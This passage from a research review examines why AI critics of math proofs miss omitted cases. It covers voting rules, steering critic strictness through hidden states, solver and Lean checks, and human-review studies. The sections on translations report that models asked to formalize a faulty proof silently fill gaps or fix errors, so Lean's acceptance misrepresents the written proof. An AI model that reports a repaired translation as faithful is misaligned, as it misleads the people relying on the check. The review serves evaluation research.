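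The repaired proofs made the largest difference. Kong's team had the models that wrote the faulty proofs revise them using the experts' suggested corrections, then added about 1,200 successful repairs as examples of sound proofs. Repairing a proof is the reverse of deleting a case, and it has an advantage for omissions because the two versions together show a gap that a model really left and what should fill it. But models also decided which repairs had succeeded, so a few of the "sound" examples may still lack a case. The table covers all types of error, so the gain for omissions alone could be larger or smaller.

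### Repeated passes

After training, a critic still catches some errors only occasionally. For these, Kong's team applied the rule from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) to the critic's eight passes, accepting a proof only if every pass accepts it. If each pass independently has a 30% chance of catching an omission, this rule catches 94% of omissions, while a strict majority vote catches about 6%. But the rule also increases false alarms. If each pass, also independently, wrongly rejects 5% of sound proofs, the eight passes together reject 34% of them (1 − 0.95⁸).

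Real passes are far from independent. A single pass of Kong's trained critic accepted 81.4% of sound proofs. If its passes had been independent, all eight would have accepted only 0.814⁸, or 19%, of sound proofs, instead of 79.4%. Sound proofs rejected by at least one pass were rejected by about nine passes in ten on average, so the passes mostly made the same errors.

Repeated critiques by the same model share a prompt and whatever gaps the training left, so they can miss the same errors. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined failed critiques of step-by-step solutions and found that the text often seemed to justify a verdict the model had already reached. If so, sampling another critique changes the wording more than the verdict.

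An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a critic can never see half of all omissions and catches the rest 60% of the time. It still catches 30% in a single pass, but repetition now has a very different effect:

| Decision rule | Every omission has a 30% chance | Half are invisible, half have a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 30% | 30% |
| Strict majority of eight | 6% | 30% |
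| Any of eight | 94% | 50% |

In the last column, a majority vote achieves nothing and the unanimous rule stops at 50%, however many passes the critic makes.

This may be one reason majority voting barely helped in *Hard2Verify*. With a single pass, gpt-oss-20B had a balanced F1 of 59.7 at low reasoning and 70.9 at high, and voting closed hardly any of that gap. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic has to check the steps in order, so more time to think helps more than extra rushed judgments. Their result doesn't conflict with Kong's, because a majority vote discards the rare objection that the unanimous rule keeps.

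Zhou's team found the same pattern on *Hard2Verify* with FARE-20B, a model trained as an evaluator. A majority vote of eight reduced false alarms, increasing the share of sound solutions accepted from 76.2% to 87.3%, but the share of first errors located stayed at about 28%. On the easier *ProcessBench*, a majority vote of four increased the share of errors Qwen3-8B located by three to five percentage points.

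Khalifa and colleagues got better results by averaging the scores of several critiques. With the same amount of computation, this worked about as well as one longer critique, and sometimes slightly better. But they measured how often the critic led to a right final answer, so the critic was not penalized for overlooking a harmless omission.

The unanimous rule becomes more practical if a second check screens each objection. Suppose this check dismisses four in five false objections and keeps nine in ten real ones. The false alarm rate then falls from 5% to 1% per pass, and from 34% to 8% over eight independent passes. Detection over the eight passes falls only from 94% to 92%. The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 could do this job. An option that needs less compute is to have the critic classify its own objections, as in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. Its prompt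 has separate categories for genuine gaps, acceptable elisions, and wrong justifications that need only a small local repair. A proof could then fail only for a genuine gap.

With a strong enough critic, requiring a proof to pass every check can be a useful standard. In their most compute-intensive search, Shao, Luo and colleagues kept revising proofs until one passed all 64 checks or the search ran out of rounds. For every competition problem that experts judged fully solved, the proof had passed all 64. This search could have favored proofs with gaps the critic couldn't detect, but the experts' assessments suggest that this wasn't a serious problem on those competitions.

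### Does stricter mean more accurate?

A critic's strictness can also be adjusted without retraining it. As a language model writes, it represents the text so far in lists of numbers called hidden states. Zhou and colleagues found that a critic's tendency to accept or reject a step shows up in the hidden state at the blank line just before its paragraph about that step. They sampled 16 critiques of each of 500 faulty solutions and selected solutions that the critic had sometimes wrongly accepted and sometimes correctly rejected. They then calculated

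strictness direction = average state before a correct rejection − average state before a wrong acceptance

Adding this direction to the hidden state while the critic writes makes the critic stricter. A second direction, calculated from sound solutions, makes it more lenient. On one part of *ProcessBench*, the strict direction reduced acceptance of faulty solutions by up to a third, and the lenient one reduced false alarms by up to 57%.

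Neither result shows that the critic became better at telling sound solutions from faulty ones. A grader who lowers the pass mark accepts more good work but also more bad work. Similarly, applying either direction to every solution improved results on one kind of solution and worsened them on the other. Fox's team saw the same trade-off with clinical notes, where an instruction to check completeness raised both detection and false alarms.

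To do better, Zhou's team added a probe, a small network that reads the critic's hidden states and estimates whether the solution is correct. If the estimate is low, the method makes the critic stricter, and if it is high, more lenient. The method also leaves a hidden state alone if it already points the right way. Improvement on both rates would be evidence of better discrimination:

| Critic and test set | Sound solutions accepted, before and after | First errors located, before and after |
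|---|---|---|
| FARE-20B, *Hard2Verify* | 76.2 → 81.0 | 28.5 → 37.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, *Hard2Verify* | 78.6 → 76.2 | 18.0 → 21.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Omni-MATH | 75.5 → 77.2 | 58.6 → 61.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, OlympiadBench | 77.9 → 76.7 | 58.4 → 60.1 |

FARE-20B improved on both measures, accepting 34 of the 42 sound solutions, up from 32, and locating 59 of the 158 first errors, up from 45. Qwen3-8B also improved on both measures on Omni-MATH problems. In the other two rows, one rate rose and the other fell, so a shift in strictness could explain much of the change.

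The extra discrimination probably comes from the probe, since the two directions alone mostly trade one kind of mistake for the other. The method's value for omissions therefore depends on what the probe has learned. In one of the team's examples, the stricter critic redid a sum and found that the solver had written x + 44 instead of x + 59. But when a case is missing, the critic wouldn't know which case to look for just by being stricter. The probe's training examples also came from a dataset whose steps were labeled automatically with the help of process reward models. If those models labeled incomplete solutions correct, the probe could learn to do the same, and the method would then make the critic more lenient on proofs that omit a case.

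## Can computation or formal proof find the missing case?

Software can find a missing case, and sometimes prove that none is missing, if someone states the problem and the cases in a form it can handle. In most systems a language model translates them into that form, and it may leave the case out again or add it without flagging the gap. A proof that Lean accepts therefore establishes the formal theorem, but it doesn't show that the written proof was complete.

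### Substitution and the full solution set

Substitution tests only the answers a solver offers, which is how a = 2 passed in Yin's experiment although a = 0 was also a solution. The same thing can happen when the problem is to find every real number a for which the maximum of |x − a| on the interval from 0 to 2 equals 2. If the solver offers only a = 2, the critic calculates that |x − 2| has a maximum of 2, at x = 0, and accepts the answer without testing the other solution, a = 0.

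The fix is to compute the whole solution set and compare it with the answer. Here the maximum always occurs at an endpoint, so it equals the larger of |a| and |a − 2|. Setting this equal to 2 gives {0, 2}, which doesn't match the answer's {2}. The comparison catches false solutions as well as missing ones. When Yin made this change, using an equation solver from the algebra library SymPy, the check rejected the incomplete answer it had passed before.

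Testing more values does not reliably expose a missing case. In a run of 20 problems, Yin's system checked some answers by sampling values and wrongly passed three of them because the samples left out the values that would have exposed the mistakes.

The computation also needs the right equation. Yin's checker passed all 42 of its own tests, but in the full system a language model split each problem into parts for the checker, and sometimes split it wrongly. The full system solved 16, 15 and 13 of the 20 problems in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 every time. These are small experiments in a single-author preprint, so they illustrate how such a check can fail but not how often.

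### Asking a solver for an uncovered case

A similar test works for case splits. Given hypotheses H and cases C₁, …, Cₖ, a critic can ask a logic solver, such as the program Z3, whether all of these can hold together:

H, not C₁, not C₂, …, not Cₖ

A critic can use a solver to check whether the problem's assumptions can all hold while every case condition is false. If they can, the solver returns an example, which belongs to a missing case. If the solver proves that they can't, the split is exhaustive. If it runs out of time, the critic still doesn't know whether a case is missing.

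A flawed proof of the false claim that n² + n + 1 is never divisible by 3 might treat only the cases where n leaves remainder 0 or 2 when divided by 3. The critic can use a solver to search for a whole number n with neither remainder. The solver returns a number with remainder 1, such as n = 1.

A second query can show whether the omission matters by adding the condition that the claim is false. For n² + n + 1, the solver can return n = 1 again, because the sum is 3. For the true claim that n² leaves remainder 0 or 1, with remainder 2 forgotten, the first query returns a number such as n = 2. The second query has no solution, because every number with remainder 2 has a square with remainder 1, so the omission does not make the claim false.

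Other omissions can be put in the same form:

| Omission | Conditions for the solver | Example it could return |
|---|---|---|
| The problem covers x > M and x < −M, but the proof treats only x > M | x > M or x < −M, and not x > M | M = 1, x = −2 |
| The solver divides x² = 3x by x | x² = 3x and x = 0 | x = 0 |
| The solver assumes a ≥ b ≥ c, but the claim allows only rotations | None of a ≥ b ≥ c, b ≥ c ≥ a or c ≥ a ≥ b | (1, 2, 3) |
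| The solver gives only f(x) = x and f(x) = −x for f(x)² = x² | f(1)² = 1 and f(2)² = 4, but neither formula fits both values | f(1) = 1, f(2) = −2 |

The last row replaces a question about every function on the real numbers with one about two values. The smaller question is enough to expose the pointwise trap, but it couldn't prove that a longer list of functions was complete.

The method depends on translating the conditions correctly. If a model mistranslates the hypotheses as "n leaves remainder 0 or 2", the solver will correctly report that the two cases cover everything, and the missing case will go undetected.

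### Zeros, endpoints and equal values

When the full query is too hard, a critic can test particular values to look for a counterexample. Random sampling is a poor way to find omitted cases because the exception is often a single point. For example, a random real number between −10 and 10 has probability zero of being exactly 0. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) tests formal statements numerically and lists isolated points among the errors its sampling can miss.

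A better search tries the likely trouble spots on purpose:

- *Zeros of a divisor.* For x² = 3x, trying x = 0 finds the lost solution.
- *Endpoints.* For x³ − 3x on the interval from −2 to 3, trying x = 3 gives 18, so the maximum can't be 2.
- *Equal values.* Setting a = b = c makes a³ + b³ + c³ equal to a²b + b²c + c²a, so a solver who claims a strict inequality is wrong.
- *Different orders.* Trying (1, 2, 3) as well as (3, 2, 1) exposes a false assumption of symmetry.

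In one of Mei and Douglas's examples, a numerical check caught an error in a graduate-level statement whose Lean version GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted. The statement claimed that a bound held with one constant C for all complex numbers z of size at most 1. For the function eᶻ, one instance of the bound reduces to |z| ≤ C|z|². This requires C to be at least 1/|z|, which is impossible for a fixed constant as z approaches 0. The models had been asked only whether the Lean version matched the text, and it did, because the text contained the same error. In the dataset that contained this statement, the numerical check flagged 41 statements labeled correct, and expert review found a real defect in all 41.

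These tools can't handle many problems. Numerical tests can't handle most limits and infinite sums, and a "find every function" problem has infinitely many unknown values. Much of geometry and combinatorics is hard to translate into conditions that a solver can use. Even for polynomial equations in whole numbers, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a solution exists. For such problems, a failed search for a counterexample is weak evidence that the proof covers every case.

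### How Lean makes a proof cover its cases

Lean accepts a proof as complete only when every case is closed, but it doesn't search for missing cases. It keeps a list of goals, each consisting of some assumptions and a statement to prove. A command can close a goal or replace it with new ones, and the proof is finished when no goals remain.

To split a proof about n² into cases in Lean, the writer first proves that every whole number leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. Lean then creates a goal for each remainder. If the writer forgets to prove the case for remainder 2, that goal stays open. If the writer leaves remainder 2 out of the split itself, they must prove that every whole number leaves remainder 0 or 1, which is false. The only way around either problem is the placeholder "sorry", which closes any goal with just a warning, so a critic has to reject proofs that contain it.

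Mathlib's "wlog" command also leaves the goal of extending the result from the assumed case to the others. For Schur's inequality, sorting the three numbers achieves this. The goal can't be proved for the false claim that (a − b)(b − c)(c − a) ≤ 0, because sorting can reverse the product's sign, and the claim fails for (1, 2, 3). For the true inequality a³ + b³ + c³ ≥ a²b + b²c + c²a, rotation settles half of the possible orders. The writer must still check the signs for the other half, which an informal solution can skip.

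The check on division is less obvious, because division in Lean must return a value for every input. Mathlib defines x/0 as 0, so writing a division by zero causes no error. The non-zero condition appears when the writer tries to simplify. Since 0/0 is 0, the rule x/x = 1 fails at x = 0, and Mathlib's version requires a proof that x ≠ 0. Cancelling a from ab = ac likewise requires a proof that a ≠ 0. A student cancelling x from x² = 3x would have to prove that x ≠ 0, which doesn't follow from the equation. In the false proof that 2 = 1, the writer would have to prove that a − b ≠ 0 after assuming a = b.

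The convention can still change what a statement means. On paper, (x² − 3x)/x = 0 has one solution, x = 3, because the left side is undefined at x = 0. In Lean, x = 0 is a solution too, since 0/0 = 0. A faithful translation needs the condition x ≠ 0.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, wrote programs that look for such hazards. When a program finds a division, it tries to prove that the divisor isn't zero and flags the division if it can't. Across 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, this produced 1,518 flags. Many are probably harmless, because the condition may appear in a form the program can't recognize. The versions also overlap, so the same problem can be counted several times.

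### When each step has its own formal check

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies Lean to ordinary written solutions. For each step, a model writes a Lean statement whose truth would support the step, and a second model tries to prove it. A small network then turns the sequence of successes and failures into a score for the solution. Of 43,652 steps, about 71% became valid Lean statements, and the second model proved 81% of those. In a test on competition problems, the system chose among five attempts by Llama 3.1 at each problem. Combining these scores with a process reward model raised accuracy from 58.1% to 60.0%.

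Proofs of individual steps were weak evidence about the whole solution. Of the steps that Safe proved, 56.7% came from solutions with the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps it failed to prove. Some of the noise comes from translating the steps into formal statements, since a model that compared the statements with the original steps judged 18.6% of the statements to be poor matches.

A missing case has no statement to check. In the proof about n² that omits remainder 2, the two written cases are true and easy to prove. For the last step, the model might write "for every whole number n, n² leaves remainder 0 or 1". This is also true, so a capable prover will work through remainder 2 itself and mark the step as proved. Adding the earlier steps as premises doesn't help, because a true theorem can be proved whatever premises it is given. A stronger prover therefore makes the omission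 more likely to go unnoticed. Checking the solver's unwritten assumption that every whole number leaves remainder 0 or 1 would expose the omission.

*FaithSieve*, which turns each small move in a proof into a statement to check, comes closest to testing this approach. It asks Lean to prove that a split's cases cover everything or, if the split looks suspicious, to prove the opposite or confirm a counterexample. A failed attempt counts as inconclusive. Before using any result from Lean, a model checks that the formal statement still matches the written move. These are the results with GPT-5.4 on 350 olympiad-style proofs:

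| Method | Verdict and first error both right |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.4 judging the proof directly | 72.3% |
| Full system with the matching check relaxed | 70.9% |
| Full system without the small moves | 60.9% |

With the matching check relaxed, the full system did slightly worse than asking the model directly. The results pool all types of error, so they don't show how many missing cases Lean found. The system also needs a written case split, so it could miss the error when a solver considers only positive numbers without saying so.

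Formal tools can also label training data, but the labels have the same limitation. *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents FoVer, a method in which Z3 labels steps in logic problems and Isabelle labels steps in formalized word problems. Isabelle checks each step assuming the others are correct, so a later error can still be labeled after an earlier one, whereas first-error labels would omit it.

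But Kamoi and colleagues used neither tool to check whether the steps together are enough. To keep the steps independent, they also excluded logic problems whose reasoning uses temporary assumptions. This removes arguments of the form "suppose n is even", which is how most case splits begin. The trained critics got better at choosing answers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the critic, accuracy on logical reasoning tasks rose from 48.2% to 54.4%. The team didn't test omissions separately, and the labels wouldn't specifically teach a critic to look for a missing case.

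### Formal statements that lose a case

Sometimes the formal statement of a theorem omits the case. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases of equality. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a widely used Lean version that contains only the inequality. Lean can therefore accept a proof that doesn't address the equality cases.

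In another of their examples, a₁, a₂, … are numbers such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum of a_d over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version does not exclude n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so at n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies 0 = 1, from which anything follows, so a prover can complete the proof without any number theory.

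Leaving out a condition can also make a theorem false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, compact means closed and bounded. The empty set is compact but contains no point where a maximum could occur, so the formal version must include the condition "non-empty", which mathematicians often leave out because they take it for granted.

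Such defects are common. The programs that Ammanamanchi's team wrote produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that the statement was impossible to prove or empty of content. The rest are warnings, and the counts include overlapping versions of the same benchmarks. An earlier audit of 367 undergraduate-level translations from ProofNet, one of those benchmarks, labeled 204 incorrect, but it counted every kind of mistranslation, not just lost cases.

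Mei and Douglas compared how many incorrect translations pass when models act as judges with how many pass a combined method that also tests numbers and looks for contradictory hypotheses. To find contradictions, a program replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and checks whether the old proof still works. If it does, the proof didn't depend on the conclusion. This test would expose the n = 0 mistake if the prover had exploited it. The table covers ProofNet and their own collection of formulas about special functions, which includes some deliberate errors.

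| Check | Incorrect among accepted, ProofNet | Correct ones flagged, ProofNet | Incorrect among accepted, special functions | Correct ones flagged, special functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 31.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 8.0% | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| Combined method | 9.2% | 14.7% | 4.8% | 45.1% |

The combined method misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms, much like a stricter proof critic. On ProofNet, where the statements had no proofs to test for contradictions, about one in eleven accepted translations was still wrong.

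### Translations that supply the missing case

Even when the theorem is formalized faithfully, the formal proof may differ from the written one. In a typical system, a model revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. If the written proof about n² omits remainder 2, the model will find the third goal still open and close it with one line. Lean then accepts the formal proof, but the translating model supplied the missing case, and the original solver's written proof is still incomplete.

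Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured how often models make this kind of repair. They deleted the justification for one step in a written proof, kept the step's conclusion, and asked seven models to translate the altered proof into Lean 4. A faithful translation would leave the conclusion unproved. Among outputs that clearly either left the gap or filled it, the models filled it in 57% to 86% of cases on one set of problems and 40% to 72% on another. The model that filled the gap least often was also the smallest, and about two-thirds of its faithful outputs had an empty proof.

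This experiment deletes the reasons for a claim but keeps the claim, so it doesn't directly test missing cases. The prompts also asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages repairs. Gui and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for preserving gaps might make them more faithful. Still, the models also restored numbers that had been altered in a proof. Apart from two systems built for translating proofs, they undid around nine in ten or more of these changes, again counting only outputs that could be classified.

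Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show the same behavior in a stronger model. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1, and told it to write that argument in Lean. The proof incorrectly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who relied on Lean's check to judge the written proof would have accepted it despite the error.

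Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. One written estimate needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in Lean. The Lean proof does establish the main theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the Lean check can't settle whether the written proof is right, because it checked a different argument.

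If the Lean proof is translated back into English, someone still has to compare the two arguments. A more promising option is to keep the first translation, before the model repairs it, and inspect the goals it left open. For the proof about n², one open goal would be the remainder 2 case. Others would come from routine algebra that the writer reasonably skipped, so the critic would still have to decide which gaps matter.

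## Do human reviewers catch the omissions that critics miss?

People miss many omissions too. In a small study, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but they caught few of either. A critic's comments can help people find more flaws, though no known study has measured this for missing cases in proofs.

### Physicians checking drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed it. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The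 physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to another summary, epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

Fox and colleagues point out that these physicians caught omissions about as often as inaccuracies, and suggest that the wide gap they measured is specific to machine critics. In the published figures, between 13 and 15 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, so every draft's detection rate was between 25% and 35%, and the rates for omissions and inaccuracies differ by at most ten percentage points.

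But four drafts are too few to settle the matter, since one subtler omission or more obvious inaccuracy could have made the detection rates differ. The physicians also had no reason to be suspicious, and 90% of them called the drafts trustworthy. A reviewer who expects faults might catch more errors of both kinds, or only more inaccuracies, which are visible on the page.

### Programmers looking for missing code

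Software researchers distinguished faults of omission from faults of commission decades ago. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) had 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers look for 34 faults in four short programs. Twenty-four were faults of commission, such as a wrong arithmetic operator, and ten were faults of omission. For example, a program that plotted points on a graph never handled negative y-values, much like a proof that misses a case.

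Each person used three methods, on a different program each time:

| Method | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Code reading | Works out what each part of the code does, builds up a description of the whole program, and compares it with the specification |
| Functional testing | Chooses test inputs from the specification, runs the program and compares the results with the specification |
| Structural testing | Chooses test inputs from the code so that every statement runs, and sees the specification only afterwards |

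Code readers and functional testers found about the same number of omissions, and both groups found significantly more than structural testers did. Among structural testers, 44% found none. They did less badly than this suggests, because each program contained only one to four omissions. Someone with a 50% chance of finding each omission would find none half the time in a program with only one.

The difference between the methods makes sense, because if a program has no code for negative values, a tester can run every line without entering a negative value. Across both kinds of testing, people ran 97% of the statements on average, and those who ran more did not tend to find more faults. A critic that checks every line of a proof only for falsehood can likewise miss a case that the proof leaves out.

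Structural testers also found fewer faults of all kinds in two of the three groups that Basili and Selby studied, so the method's weakness wasn't limited to omissions. The experiment is better evidence about how to look for omissions than about whether they are harder for people to find than other faults.

It also shows that reviewers can badly overestimate how much they have found. The professionals estimated that they had found 75% of the faults but had found only 50%. Code readers' estimates tracked their results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79, while functional testers' estimates had no relation to theirs. A reviewer's feeling that nothing is missing may therefore be weak evidence, even when the reviewer used a method relatively good at finding omissions.

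### Checklists and procedures

In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested whether a checklist helps. Working in teams of three, 48 graduate students inspected requirements documents, which state what a planned program must do. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers and reported it under the same title.

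The documents described a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. They contained 42 and 26 known faults, all of which had arisen naturally. Every reviewer received a list of fault types, including omissions such as missing functions. Some teams had only this list, while others also had a checklist of detailed questions. In the remaining teams, each member followed a step-by-step procedure for finding a different class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing or ambiguous functions.

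The table gives the average percentage of known faults that a team found:

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of fault types only | 43 | 31 | 24 | 27 |
| Checklist | 41 | 24 | 17 | 15 |
| Separate procedures | 57 | 45 | 43 | 33 |

The checklist did not help the students, and the professionals did significantly worse with it than without it. Both groups did best with the procedures, even though these addressed only about half the faults that the checklist covered. Each professional average comes from only two inspections, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. The methods rank in the same order in every column, except that the first two differ little for the students reading the water-level document.

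Porter and Votta argue that checklist questions are too general and don't tell the reviewer how to answer them. For a proof, such a question would be "Are all the cases covered?" A procedure would tell the reviewer to list every remainder n can leave, then find the lines that deal with each one. This procedure resembles the closed checks that helped critics with clinical notes, which suggests that such checks help people too.

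However, the results combine all types of fault, so they don't show that the procedure for missing functions helped reviewers find more of them. The teams with procedures also divided the work between their members, while everyone in the other teams looked for every type of fault. Either the procedures or the division of labor could explain the improvement.

### Why there is no good baseline for proofs

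PRMBench provides the closest human baseline in mathematics. People did almost as well on missing prerequisites as on factual errors, but the altered steps often contained text that readers could question.

Benchmarks of model-written proofs can't give a better figure, because they use human judgment as the correct answer. If the annotators of *Hard2Verify* overlooked a missing case, the proof is labeled sound, and a critic that points out the gap is marked as raising a false alarm. Agreement between annotators wouldn't reveal the problem if they all overlooked the same case.

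A direct test would delete cases from some copies of sound proofs, plant written errors in others, and give both kinds to mathematicians without telling them which is which. Half of the mathematicians would also see a critic's comments. No known study has isolated omissions this way, with or without a critic, so the effect of a critic's comments has to be inferred from other tasks.

### What a critic's comments add

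The most detailed early evidence comes from Saunders and colleagues, who asked people to list every flaw they could find in short summaries. Some people worked alone, while others also saw up to eight comments from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The models are from 2022 and far weaker than current ones, but few later experiments measure the reviewer's own contribution as carefully.

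Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. Reviewers given the model's comments found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without them. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A reviewer who sees many comments might simply accept bad ones. To check, the authors of the misleading summaries judged whether each flaw on a reviewer's list was real:

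| Per summary | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed flaws that were real | 73% | 71% |
| Real flaws listed | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Mistaken flaws listed, calculated from the rows above | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The comments therefore added about two real flaws for every mistaken one. The reviewers' standards hardly dropped, but they were no better at filtering out the model's mistakes than at avoiding their own.

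The largest increase was in coverage flaws, where the summary leaves out something it should contain. In one example from the training data, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the comment said it should mention that the setting is a video game. This increase is compatible with the evidence that critics are poor at finding omissions, because every summary leaves out most of the original text and a model can almost always name something that is absent. Most of the model's comments were about coverage, and minor flaws increased more than serious ones. The result shows that people will use a critic's comments about omissions, but it doesn't show that the critic finds the omissions that matter.

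People working with CriticGPT, the OpenAI code critic that McAleese and colleagues tested, filtered out some of its false bug reports. A reviewer can often show that a reported bug isn't real by running the code or reading the line in question, but false reports of omissions are harder to dismiss.

### Checking a comment about a missing case

A reviewer can test a critic's objection that a step contains a false identity by substituting a number. To check an objection that a case is missing, the reviewer has to decide whether the case can occur and whether the proof already covers it elsewhere.

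Take the claim that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p greater than 3. A solver writes:

1. Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers. One of them is divisible by 4, so their product, p² − 1, is divisible by 8.
2. Since p leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3, either p − 1 or p + 1 is divisible by 3.
3. So p² − 1 is divisible by 24.

A critic comments that the solver never considers remainder 0. To judge this comment, the reviewer has to notice that a prime with remainder 0 is divisible by 3 and so must be 3 itself, which the claim excludes. The comment is therefore a false alarm. If the claim were about every odd prime, steps 1 to 3 could stay the same, but the comment would be right and the omission would be fatal, because 3² − 1 is only 8.

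A proof can also cover a case without mentioning it where the critic expects it. Suppose a solver is proving that the larger of two numbers a and b equals (a + b + |a − b|)/2. The solver first notes that swapping a and b changes nothing, so we may assume a ≥ b. Then |a − b| = a − b, and the formula gives a. A critic that overlooks the opening remark might report that the case a < b is missing. The reviewer has to find the remark and confirm that the symmetry holds, which it does here.

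| Critic's comment | What the reviewer has to check |
|---|---|
| "This identity is false" | One substitution, if the critic gives a number that breaks it |
| "The solver never considers remainder 0" | Whether the hypotheses allow remainder 0, then the rest of the proof |
| "The solver never considers a < b" | Whether an earlier step covers it, and whether that step is valid |

A critic can make an omission easier to confirm by including an example. A reviewer can check "The claim covers p = 3, no step deals with it, and 3² − 1 = 8" in seconds. If the theorem is true, the critic can't give a counterexample, but it can still name a value from the missing case. The reviewer then knows the case exists and only has to look for an argument that covers it.

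Review teams can also drop correct comments. In the inspections that Porter and Votta ran, each team met to combine its members' findings. During these meetings, the teams of professionals found another 5.0% of the known faults but omitted from their reports 6.7% that a member had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that reviewers may have been talked out of some of these faults or been unable to reconstruct what they had seen. Omissions seem especially likely to be dropped this way, since the reviewer who noticed one has no faulty line to point to.

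### When the critic reports nothing

A reviewer who has seen a critic catch many written errors may assume that a proof with no comments is complete. No study seems to have tested whether people reviewing proofs do this. The physicians' trust in faulty drafts shows that people can approve incomplete text, but no critic had checked those drafts. The experiment by Saunders and colleagues doesn't answer the question either, because their model had to comment even on perfect summaries, and reviewers never saw a critic with nothing to report.

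Their results give a reason to be cautious when a model makes no comments. Models could sometimes recognize that an answer was flawed without being able to state the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. In such cases, an empty list of comments omits the model's judgment that the answer is flawed. A separate score for the whole solution could preserve some of that information, although it wouldn't show the reviewer where to look.

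An invented example shows why silence matters more for omissions. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds half of all faults. A critic finds 80% of written errors but only 30% of omissions, and the reviewer accepts 90% of its correct comments. If the reviewer finds a share s of the faults that the critic doesn't report, together they find:

- written errors: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × s
- omissions: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × s

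| Faults the reviewer finds when the critic reports nothing | Written errors found | Omissions found |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as careful as before | 82% | 62% |
| 30% | 78% | 48% |
| 10% | 74% | 34% |

A reviewer who relaxes still finds more written errors than before, because the critic catches most of them. But the reviewer finds less than the original 50% of omissions once s drops below about 33%. If one fault in five is an omission, the most relaxed reviewer finds 66% of all faults, up from 50% without the critic, but far fewer omissions. The critic would therefore look successful in a trial that counted only total faults.

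The example also assumes that the omissions a critic misses are no harder for people to find than the ones it catches. If people and critics tend to overlook the same cases, the reviewer would find fewer of the remaining omissions even when paying full attention.

Showing reviewers everything the critic checked, with the step where it found each item, could make a lack of comments less misleading. For the claim about every odd prime, the list might show that the proof covers remainders 1 and 2 in step 2. A reviewer could then see that remainder 0 is missing from the list, which an empty set of comments would hide. But a long list of items marked "present" might reassure reviewers too much, so this needs testing with real reviewers and incomplete proofs.
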